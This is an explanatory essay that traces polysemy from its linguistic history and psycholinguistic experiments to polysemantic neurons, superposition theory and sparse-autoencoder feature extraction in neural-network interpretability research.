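# Polysemy, polysemantic neurons and superposition: from words with many senses to neural-network interpretability

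## Words with several senses and how word vectors store them

In linguistics, polysemy means that one word has several related senses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work internally, have borrowed the idea and call a single unit of a network polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They explain much of this by superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has units by letting the representations overlap. Whether the linguistic term suits these units is debatable.

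A polysemous word has several related senses. "Chicken", for example, can mean the bird or its meat, and English speakers can see the connection. Homonyms are unrelated words with the same form, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the club. A word can also be vague, with a single sense that context makes more specific. A boy and a cheetah move differently when they run, but "run" doesn't need a separate dictionary definition for each. A monosemous word has only one sense, and "hotel" comes close to that. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, report that about 7% of English words are homonyms and about 84% are polysemous, citing the psychologist Jennifer Rodd and colleagues.

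Courbon (2020), in *Aux origines de la notion de polysémie en français*, traces the term "polysemy" to Joseph Halévy, an orientalist who used *polysémie* in the 1870s for cuneiform signs that could each stand for several words. Halévy used this property to argue that the language behind the script was Semitic. Dictionaries of French credit the term to Michel Bréal, the philologist who named semantics. Bréal moved in the same learned circles in Paris as Halévy, took up the term in 1887 and gave it two chapters of the *Essai de sémantique* (1897), whose quick success attached it to his name. The English adjective "polysemous" is older than both men's usage. Courbon found it in an 1853 essay, where it describes the "Eh!" of a man from Naples.

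Counting a word's senses is much harder than defining what a sense is. Trott and Bergen borrow the example of the verb "paint" from the linguist David Tuggy. People paint portraits in oils, landscapes in watercolours, stripes on a car park and make-up on a face. A common test is to put two uses under one verb and check whether the result sounds odd. "Ann is painting and so is Ben" sounds odd if Ann is at an easel and Ben is marking a road, so the verb seems to have two senses. But the same pairing sounds fine if the sentence is about getting the colour on evenly. Different tests also conflict with one another. "Book" can mean the text or the physical object, which looks like two senses, yet a reader can say in one sentence that they enjoyed a book and wish it had larger print.

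The line between related and unrelated meanings is also unclear, and a word's history does not settle it. "Flour" and "flower" go back to one French word and shared a spelling until the 18th century, but they now count as homonyms. Some linguists therefore treat homonymy, polysemy and vagueness as parts of a single scale. Kilgarriff (1992), in *Polysemy*, went further and argued that words do not in general have a finite number of discrete meanings, because lexicographers describe only the uses that occur reasonably often, and a word has an indefinite range of extended uses beyond those. Dictionaries fit this view, since a pocket edition lists fewer senses per word than the full edition and sometimes divides them differently. Any method that claims to recover a word's senses therefore has to be scored against a list that depends on someone's choices about how to divide them.

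### How people recognise ambiguous words

The distinction between related senses and unrelated meanings is fuzzy, but it affects how quickly people recognise words. In a lexical decision experiment, a person sees or hears an item and presses a button to indicate whether it is a real word. Earlier studies had found that people responded faster to ambiguous words, and theorists had assumed that unrelated meanings were the reason. In *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity*, Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2002) separated the two kinds of ambiguity. In all three of their experiments, people responded faster to words like "twist", which has many related senses, and more slowly to words like "bark", which has two unrelated meanings.

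The design is clearest in an earlier conference paper, *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* by Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000). A word counted as having unrelated meanings if an online dictionary gave it two or more entries. It counted as having many or few senses according to the number of definitions in that dictionary and in WordNet, a database of English words and their senses. Combining these two distinctions gave four groups: "pupil" (two entries, few senses), "slip" (two entries, many senses), "cage" (one entry, few senses) and "mask" (one entry, many senses). Rodd and colleagues balanced the groups for familiarity, frequency and length. With written words and 23 usable participants, many senses clearly sped up responses, while unrelated meanings slowed them, as expected, but not significantly. With spoken words and 22 participants, both effects were clear.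 The slowdown seems to be the less reliable effect, at least in print.

*For Better or Worse*, by Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2001), explains this with a small artificial network. It has 300 units, 100 for a word's spelling and 200 for its meaning, and each unit is either on or off. Every meaning is a pattern across the same 200 units. Given a spelling, the network keeps updating its units until the pattern stops changing. When one spelling goes with two unrelated patterns, the two compete for the shared units and settling takes longer. In the conditions where the network had learned the ambiguous words well, unambiguous words had an advantage in settling time of 11% to 41%.

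Related senses were harder to model. Rodd and colleagues first treated them as random noise around a core meaning, but this slowed the network down too, whereas related senses speed people up. They concluded that senses vary in a more restricted way. For example, "twist" may lose its pain-related features in some contexts, but it never gains the feature of having legs. On their account, patterns that vary this way all lie within one stable region and widen it, so the network reaches it sooner.

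### Neurons, vectors and features

The units of a network like this are artificial neurons. In most modern networks, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a 300-neuron layer form an ordered list of 300 numbers, called a vector. A vector can also be seen as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, just as two numbers describe an arrow on a map. The vector's direction is the way the arrow points, regardless of its length. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

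A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as that a text is in French or that a picture contains a wheel. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, though they disagree on the exact definition. That direction may align with a single neuron or involve hundreds of them.

A word embedding, or word vector, is a vector that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn embeddings from very large collections of text. They rely on a principle that goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth, that the words around a word reveal its sense. "Shoe" and "jacket" appear near similar words, so their vectors point in similar directions. These programs distinguish words only by spelling, so "tie" gets one vector for the neckwear, the drawn match and the act of making a knot.

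### The vector for "tie"

Many researchers thought a single vector captured several senses poorly, and some trained a separate vector for each sense. Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018) that a word's ordinary vector already contains its senses.

Their claim starts from a thought experiment. Somebody goes through the whole text collection and replaces each "tie" with *tie-clothing* where it means the garment, *tie-match* where it means a drawn match, and so on, then trains a vector for each new token while holding all the other words' vectors fixed. The ordinary vector should then be close to a weighted sum of these hypothetical ones:

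$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx p_{\text{clothing}}\, v_{\text{tie-clothing}} + p_{\text{match}}\, v_{\text{tie-match}} + \ldots$$

Each weight $p$ is one sense's share of the word's occurrences. If 600 of 1,000 uses of "tie" are about clothing and 400 are about sport, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the senses have toy vectors of two numbers, (1, 0) for clothing and (0, 1) for sport. The vector for "tie" is then (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to the clothing vector.

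Such a simple result is surprising because the training of word2vec and GloVe is thoroughly nonlinear. The proof assumes an idealised model of how text arises. Each point in a text has a topic vector $c$, and the probability of a word $w$ with vector $v_w$ is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, so words whose vectors point the same way as the topic are far more likely to appear. From this, Arora and colleagues derive that a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average of the vectors in the stretches of text around it, with the same transformation for every word. The average over all 1,000 stretches around "tie" equals 0.6 times the average over the 600 clothing stretches plus 0.4 times the average over the 400 sporting ones, and a linear transformation preserves such weighted sums.

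Real text does not follow the model, so the result needs testing. To test the step about averages, Arora and colleagues fitted the transformation on two-thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real vectors, compared with about 0.58 without the transformation.

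To test the sum itself, they needed words whose senses they already knew, so they made some. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced every occurrence of either word with one invented word, trained vectors for the invented words and compared each vector with the predicted sum. With 10 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the embedding method. With 30,000 pairs, which use up about 90% of the vocabulary, it was 0.75 to 0.77. Two random directions in 300 dimensions seldom have a cosine above 0.15, so even the lower figures are far above chance. The larger test is also more demanding, because most of the words surrounding an invented word are themselves invented. However, cosine similarity measures only direction and ignores length, so it somewhat overstates how well the formula predicts the exact vector. The squared distance between the learned and predicted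 vectors was about 0.3 of the predicted vector's squared length with 10 pairs, and between 0.5 and 0.7 with 30,000.

Randomly paired words are, in effect, artificial homonyms. Arora and colleagues use "polysemous" both for words with related senses and for homonyms such as "bat". The weights in their formula depend only on counts, so it applies to "bark" and "twist" in the same way, although related senses, like those of "twist", presumably have vectors that are closer together to begin with.

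### Splitting the sum

Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts. The toy vector (0.6, 0.4) equals 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1). It also equals 0.6 × (0.8, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0.3, 0.4), and infinitely many other sums. These two sums both use the correct weights, so even somebody who knew how often each sense occurred could not tell which parts were right.

Arora and colleagues get round this by splitting every word in the vocabulary at once. If there is a direction for talk about clothing, it should help to build the vectors for "jacket" and "shoe" as well as "tie". An arbitrary pair like (0.8, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4) may reproduce one word perfectly and be useless for the others. So they look for a limited stock of shared directions $A_1, \ldots, A_m$ from which they can rebuild every word $w$:

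$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

Here $\alpha_{w,j}$ is the amount of direction $j$ in word $w$, and $\eta_w$ is the part of the word's vector that the sum doesn't reproduce. At most $k$ of the amounts for each word can be nonzero. A computer alternates between adjusting the directions and adjusting the amounts to make the total squared error over all words small. This technique, already familiar in neuroscience and image processing, is called sparse coding or dictionary learning. It is "sparse" because each word uses only a few directions.

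They ran it on 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia and settled on about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms of discourse, with at most five per word. A 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 directions at right angles to one another, so 2,000 atoms have to overlap. Interpretability researchers now call this superposition, and those at the AI company Anthropic later acknowledged the precedent. Arora and colleagues used "linear superposition" to mean only that the vectors for a word's senses are added together.

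The two settings, 2,000 atoms and at most five per word, were chosen by experiment. Rerunning the search from different random starting points gave back a large fraction of the atoms nearly unchanged, and merging two runs gave a set of about the same size, which suggests that 2,000 is not an arbitrary number for these vectors. Around 100 of the atoms appeared to mean nothing and were discarded. The atoms in a word tend to be quite different from one another, so their squared amounts cannot add up to much more than the squared length of the word's vector. A sixth or seventh atom would therefore often be too small to distinguish from noise.

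The five atoms for "tie" are easy to interpret from the words nearest to each. One has "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat". Two cover the sporting sense, one with "season", "teams" and "league" and the other with "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser". The fourth has "wires" and "cables". The fifth, with "operatic", "soprano" and "baritone", is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong, and "spring" has the same problem after sensible atoms for car suspension, flowers and creeks. Using the same limit on atoms for every word makes such extras likely, though the results were no better when they let the limit vary from word to word.

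A mistake like the operatic "tie" is easy to spot by eye, but judging the method over many words requires a test with known answers. Arora and colleagues devised one called the police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses in WordNet and had college students describe each sense with eight related words; the list for the animal sense of "bat" included "nocturnal", "cave" and "wing". In each round, the algorithm gets one word and 20 of these lists, and has to pick out those that describe the word's own senses rather than senses of other words. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct (precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). A word in the test has about 3.5 true senses, so less than a fifth of random picks would be correct. Non-native English speakers who took the same test did about as well as the algorithm.

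Some of that score comes from the whole word vector rather than its atoms. WordNet distinguishes far more senses than the 2,000 atoms can represent individually, so an atom is usually coarser than a dictionary sense and marks a topic, such as clothing, that many words share. Arora and colleagues therefore ranked each list by its similarity to the whole word vector as well as to the atoms. They also pooled the atoms of a word's inflected forms, so that "ties" and "tied" could add atoms missing from "tie".

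## The neuron for cats and cars, and the theory of superposition

A single number in the vector for "tie" means little by itself, as researchers expected, but they had higher hopes for single neurons in networks that classify photographs. After studying such neurons for thousands of hours, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that most of them are understandable. In InceptionV1, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, one neuron responds to curves at a certain angle, for example, and another to dog heads. But neuron 4e:55 (unit 55 in layer 4e) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

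Olah and colleagues looked for a visual property shared by cats and cars that the neuron might detect. They used feature visualization, a method that repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. If the neuron detected a shared property, the images should show it. Instead they show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This is a judgement by eye, so it can't exclude a shared property that people fail to recognise. Descriptions of the neuron also vary. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes what seems to be the same neuron as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

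The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a polysemantic feature as one that "responds to multiple unrelated latent variables". A latent variable is a fact about the scene that must be inferred from the pixels, such as whether it contains a cat. A pure feature, by contrast, responds to only one latent variable. A neuron that fires for dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both cases are dog heads. The word "unrelated" makes the definition closer to homonymy than to what linguists call polysemy. Later papers mostly say "monosemantic" instead of "pure" and use "feature" for the property a neuron responds to, so a polysemantic neuron responds to several features.

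Olah and colleagues cared about these neurons because they wanted to work out how a network functions from its weights. If a wheel neuron has a large positive weight to a car neuron, wheels count as evidence for cars. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, and a single weight combines them all. If that weight is large and positive, any one of them might be the reason.

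### A car detector spread over dog neurons

InceptionV1 suggests that a network can have polysemantic neurons even after it has learned to separate the things they detect. A neuron in layer 4c is a clean car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

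So the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, which shows that the mixing was not forced by a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them from the combined activations of several neurons, though not from any single one. It is harder to establish from one circuit in one network that the mixing happens because it saves neurons.

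### Where the two terms came from

*Zoom In* does not document where "polysemantic" came from. Olah and colleagues say in introducing the glossary that some of their terms are new and others uncommon, but they don't say which kind this one is. None of the essay's 44 references is a work of linguistics. The closest are computer-science papers about language, including one on word2vec. In the 2017 article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". The blog post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* points out that linguists tend to prefer the adjective "polysemic". The word clearly resembles the linguistic term, but these works don't establish whether anyone took it directly from linguistics.

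The history of "superposition" is clearer, though its best-known account changed after publication. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the theory that most later work uses. In the first version, they traced the idea to two origins, polysemantic neurons and work on storing several whole networks in the same weights, and did not cite Arora and colleagues. In the current version, they cite Arora and colleagues' work on word senses as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and describe the research on polysemantic neurons as running in parallel. They also thank two researchers for pointing out related work they had missed in the first version.

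The two lines had at least one person in common, Gabriel Goh, who co-authored *Zoom In* and, according to the current version, extended the idea of Arora and colleagues to other kinds of vectors.

Elhage and colleagues hold that superposition can occur in word vectors as well as in layers of neurons. The individual coordinates of a word vector have no special status, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next step gives the same results. In a layer of neurons, by contrast, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Polysemanticity is the observation that many features still don't, and superposition is one explanation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition.

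### A network with known features

Nobody has the true list of InceptionV1's features, so nobody can check directly whether it represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. They avoided the problem in their experiments by making up the features themselves.

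Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$, one per feature. A feature is zero most of the time, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights whose column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $h$ is the compressed version of the input. The network reads the features back with the same weights, adds an adjustable constant $b$ (the bias) to each, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the following error, or loss, as small as possible:

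$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ says how much an error on feature $i$ counts. In a classifier of dog breeds, floppy ears would have high importance.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with $W = [1, 0]$, or let them share the dimension in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. If the biases are zero and the input is (0.8, 0), sharing gives $h = 0.8$. Reading this back gives 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. But if the input is (0.8, 0.5), then $h = 0.3$ and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0), which is wrong on both features. This kind of error, where one active feature disturbs another, is called interference.

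Sharing therefore fails only when both features are active. If each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, this happens with probability $p^2$. Each reconstructed value is then off by the smaller of the two inputs. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and there are two features, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$. If the network instead drops one feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is active. The square of a single random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected loss is $p/3$. At $p = 0.05$, the expected loss from dropping a feature is 20 times the expected loss from sharing.

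With zero biases, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature for every $p$ below 1. Biases change this because they let the network fill in a dropped feature's average value, $p/2$, instead of zero. That reduces the loss from dropping it to $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| Probability $p$ that a feature is active | Sharing, zero bias | Dropping one, zero bias | Dropping one, best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
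| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.267 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The bias makes almost no difference for rare features, with sharing still about 19 times better at $p = 0.05$, but it reverses the result for common ones. If the sharing network's biases stay at zero, the two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57. Adjusting those biases too would raise the crossover somewhat.

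In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for zero biases and found another solution, in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. The network then returns the average of the two features for each one. This solution is best when both features are important and often active. For equally important features, its expected loss is also $p/3 - p^2/4$, so it becomes better than sharing at the same value of $p$.

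### What happens with more features

With many features, the network has to weigh the benefit of representing each one against the interference it causes. For a version of the network without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to write the loss as two sums:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, since a feature with no direction has length $\lVert W_i\rVert = 0$. The second is interference, which increases whenever two directions are not at right angles. In this version, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. With ReLU it can, because when only one feature is active, any other feature whose direction points partly the opposite way gets a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero without adding to the loss. A negative bias can remove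 small positive values as well.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions in which to represent them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. If each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to a corner, a feature with value 1 shows up as about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. ReLU sets the −0.81 to zero, and the trained networks used a slight negative bias to reduce the 0.31.

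A larger network had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The version without ReLU always represented only the five most important features. The version with ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As features became active less often, it represented more of them, first by pairing the less important ones in opposite directions and eventually by putting every feature in superposition. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in essentially the same way.

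This packing has a limit. A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but when several features are active at once, their interference adds up. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues argue that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to $m/(p \log(1/p))$. Doubling the dimensions doubles this limit, and rarer features raise it.

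The switch between strategies is often sudden. To study it, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, varied how often the features were active, and trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature was either ignored, put in superposition or given the dimension to itself, with abrupt changes between these outcomes. These jumps occur because each strategy in the calculation above has its own loss, and the best weights switch from one arrangement to another when two losses cross. If the second feature is a tenth as important, dropping it is better at $p = 0.5$, with a loss of about 0.010 compared with 0.046 for sharing. At $p = 0.05$, sharing is better, with a loss of 0.0005 compared with 0.0016 for dropping it. McGrath's exact solution shows that the best weights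 change smoothly at some boundaries.

Which features appear together also matters. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features, which were always active at the same time, and on anticorrelated features, which never were. The networks put correlated features at right angles, where they don't interfere, if there was room. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with less still, they merged them into one. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the features were active less than about 5% of the time, but all three had merged by about 25%. Anticorrelated features ended up in opposite directions. This fits the explanation that *Zoom In* gives for the car circuit, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. Polysemantic neurons in different networks may therefore combine the same features, so a recurring odd combination does not prove that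 its parts have something in common.

### Clean and polysemantic neurons in one network

None of this involves neurons in the strict sense, because the compressed layer $h$ has no activation function and one could rotate it freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to $h$ as well. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

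That network only had to copy its input, which didn't really need the extra ReLU. As a better test, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a task that does need it, outputting the absolute values of features that range from −1 to 1. A ReLU neuron can handle only one side of zero, so each feature needs two of them: $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none shared a neuron.

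When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 1%, the network had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones mostly represented the most important features. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. So superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, and a network can both store features in superposition and compute with them.

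Many of these neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The main feature caused nearly all of the strongest activations, while weaker ones had various causes. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it was monosemantic. Earlier work on language models had found neurons that looked monosemantic until researchers examined their weaker activations.

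### From toy networks to real ones

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research reproduced several of these results, so there is little doubt about how the toy networks behave. Redwood also found that the boundaries between strategies look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. Elhage and colleagues thought this link might carry over too. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes, or about how the features move during training.

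Elhage and colleagues had only indirect evidence from real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers. Those layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges that early layers detect, and the theory predicts more superposition for rarer features. In language models, they found that neurons in the first layers are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that these layers may have to distinguish uses of the same string of letters, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Each use is rare, so the theory again predicts a lot of superposition. Both observations fit the theory, but Elhage and colleagues had no measurement of how rare the features in these networks are.

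A small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello provided a more demanding test of the assumption that features are directions. The model seemed to keep track of the board, but researchers could not read the colour on each square from a simple direction. Olah suggested that a different set of features might still be linear. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, then found directions for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When Nanda changed the activations along these directions, the model made moves that were legal on the altered board. This supports the assumption, though it doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

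For large language models, superposition was still mainly a hypothesis in 2025. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) says that a series of studies "postulate" it. But it already affected how researchers at Anthropic studied these models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss weights that seem to connect two features only because the features overlap. They say they studied attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached its output for one input, mainly to avoid such weights. To explain a model's behaviour in general, researchers would have to separate these accidental connections from useful ones, which they consider a central problem. Their own experiments on it were again in toy networks.

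## Splitting 512 neurons into thousands of features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they tried to make networks easier to understand by training them without polysemantic neurons, but gave up. They allowed only a few neurons to be active at once, and in the extreme case only one. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of several active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

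They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. Language models learn by reducing cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise divides its prediction among three tokens. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

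So training favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated things. The model has merged A and B and has no other neuron that could distinguish them, so this isn't superposition. The result depends on how we measure the error. With squared error, both strategies in this example have the same average loss of 1/2, so the model gains nothing by mixing. But language models aren't trained with squared error, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a language model's architecture could not make it fully monosemantic.

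Superposition is therefore only one possible cause of polysemanticity, and Lawrence Chan suggests several others in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. A layer might have fewer features than neurons and still spread each one over several neurons, because training reached a good but untidy solution. It might also use one neuron for two features that usually occur together. Some calculations require mixed neurons. A network can multiply $x$ by $y$ using the identity $xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$, with neurons that respond to sums and differences. Someone testing one input at a time would find that these neurons fire for a large $x$ or a large $y$, and might call them polysemantic.

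Chan's remaining explanations drop the assumption that features are directions. In InceptionV1, multiplying all the activations in one layer by the same number can change the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen", even though the direction of the activations stays the same. A network might also memorise data in something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features at all. Chan had no confirmed case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably caused a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see. The cause determines how researchers can separate the features. Rotating the activation space may be enough if a layer represents fewer features than it has neurons, but if it represents more, researchers need more directions than there are neurons, which no rotation can provide.

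### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues looked for such a list with dictionary learning, the technique that Arora and colleagues had used on word vectors. A word has one vector, but a layer produces a new vector of activations for every token it processes, so there is far more data to fit. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to do the splitting in a single step. For a vector of activations $x$, it calculates

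$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a constant from the activations, multiplies the result by a table of weights $W_e$, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. This gives one number $f_i$ for each feature, which measures how active that feature is. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by that number and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

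$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few features. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

The toy network that stored two features as opposite directions in one dimension shows how this can work. An autoencoder with two encoder weights, 1 and −1, turns a compressed value of 0.8 into the features (0.8, 0) and a value of −0.5 into (0, 0.5). It recovers two features from one number, as long as only one is active at a time.

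Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods of dictionary learning but preferred the sparse autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of the network, so it should be about as good as the network at separating features. During training, some of the autoencoder's features stop responding to any input, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

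### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

They tested the method on a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of text and collected the layer's activations on 8 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Of those features, 168 never activated on 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million, so the researchers left both groups out of most of their analysis.

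The neurons in this layer are hard to describe. One responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Many of the learned features look much more specific, and Bricken and colleagues tested a few of them in detail.

One such feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not respond to the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but another Arabic feature responded in exactly those places.

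They also checked how the feature affects the model's predictions. This is a separate test because the autoencoder receives only the layer's activations, not the model's output. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the text it produced changed to match the feature.

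No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Only one neuron in the layer has any Arabic among the 20 examples that activate it most, and only one of those examples contains Arabic. At least 27 neurons contribute substantially to the feature's direction, so a researcher who examined neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the feature.

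Bricken and colleagues chose features like this one because they were easy to test. To see how typical they were, one co-author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12. This was a small sample with a single rater, but an automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to judge which tokens that unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

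To check whether the structure of text alone could produce interpretable features, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. It found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Training had therefore given the original transformer's activations a structure that the text alone doesn't explain.

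It is harder to say how much of the layer these features account for. Replacing the layer's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features worsens the model's predictions only 21% as much as removing the layer's output does, so the features recover 79% of the layer's effect. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovers 94.5%. These figures include features that nobody can interpret, so they measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer rather than how well people understand it. Bricken and colleagues expect each further percentage point to require more features than the last.

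### How larger dictionaries split features

The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a clear example in base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, which seems to respond to every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

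Of the three features, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. Two adjacent digits form one token, so a single-digit token is likely to be followed by something other than a digit. The digit feature improves the model's predictions by making another digit much less likely. The third feature puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to respond to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish these from other base64 strings.

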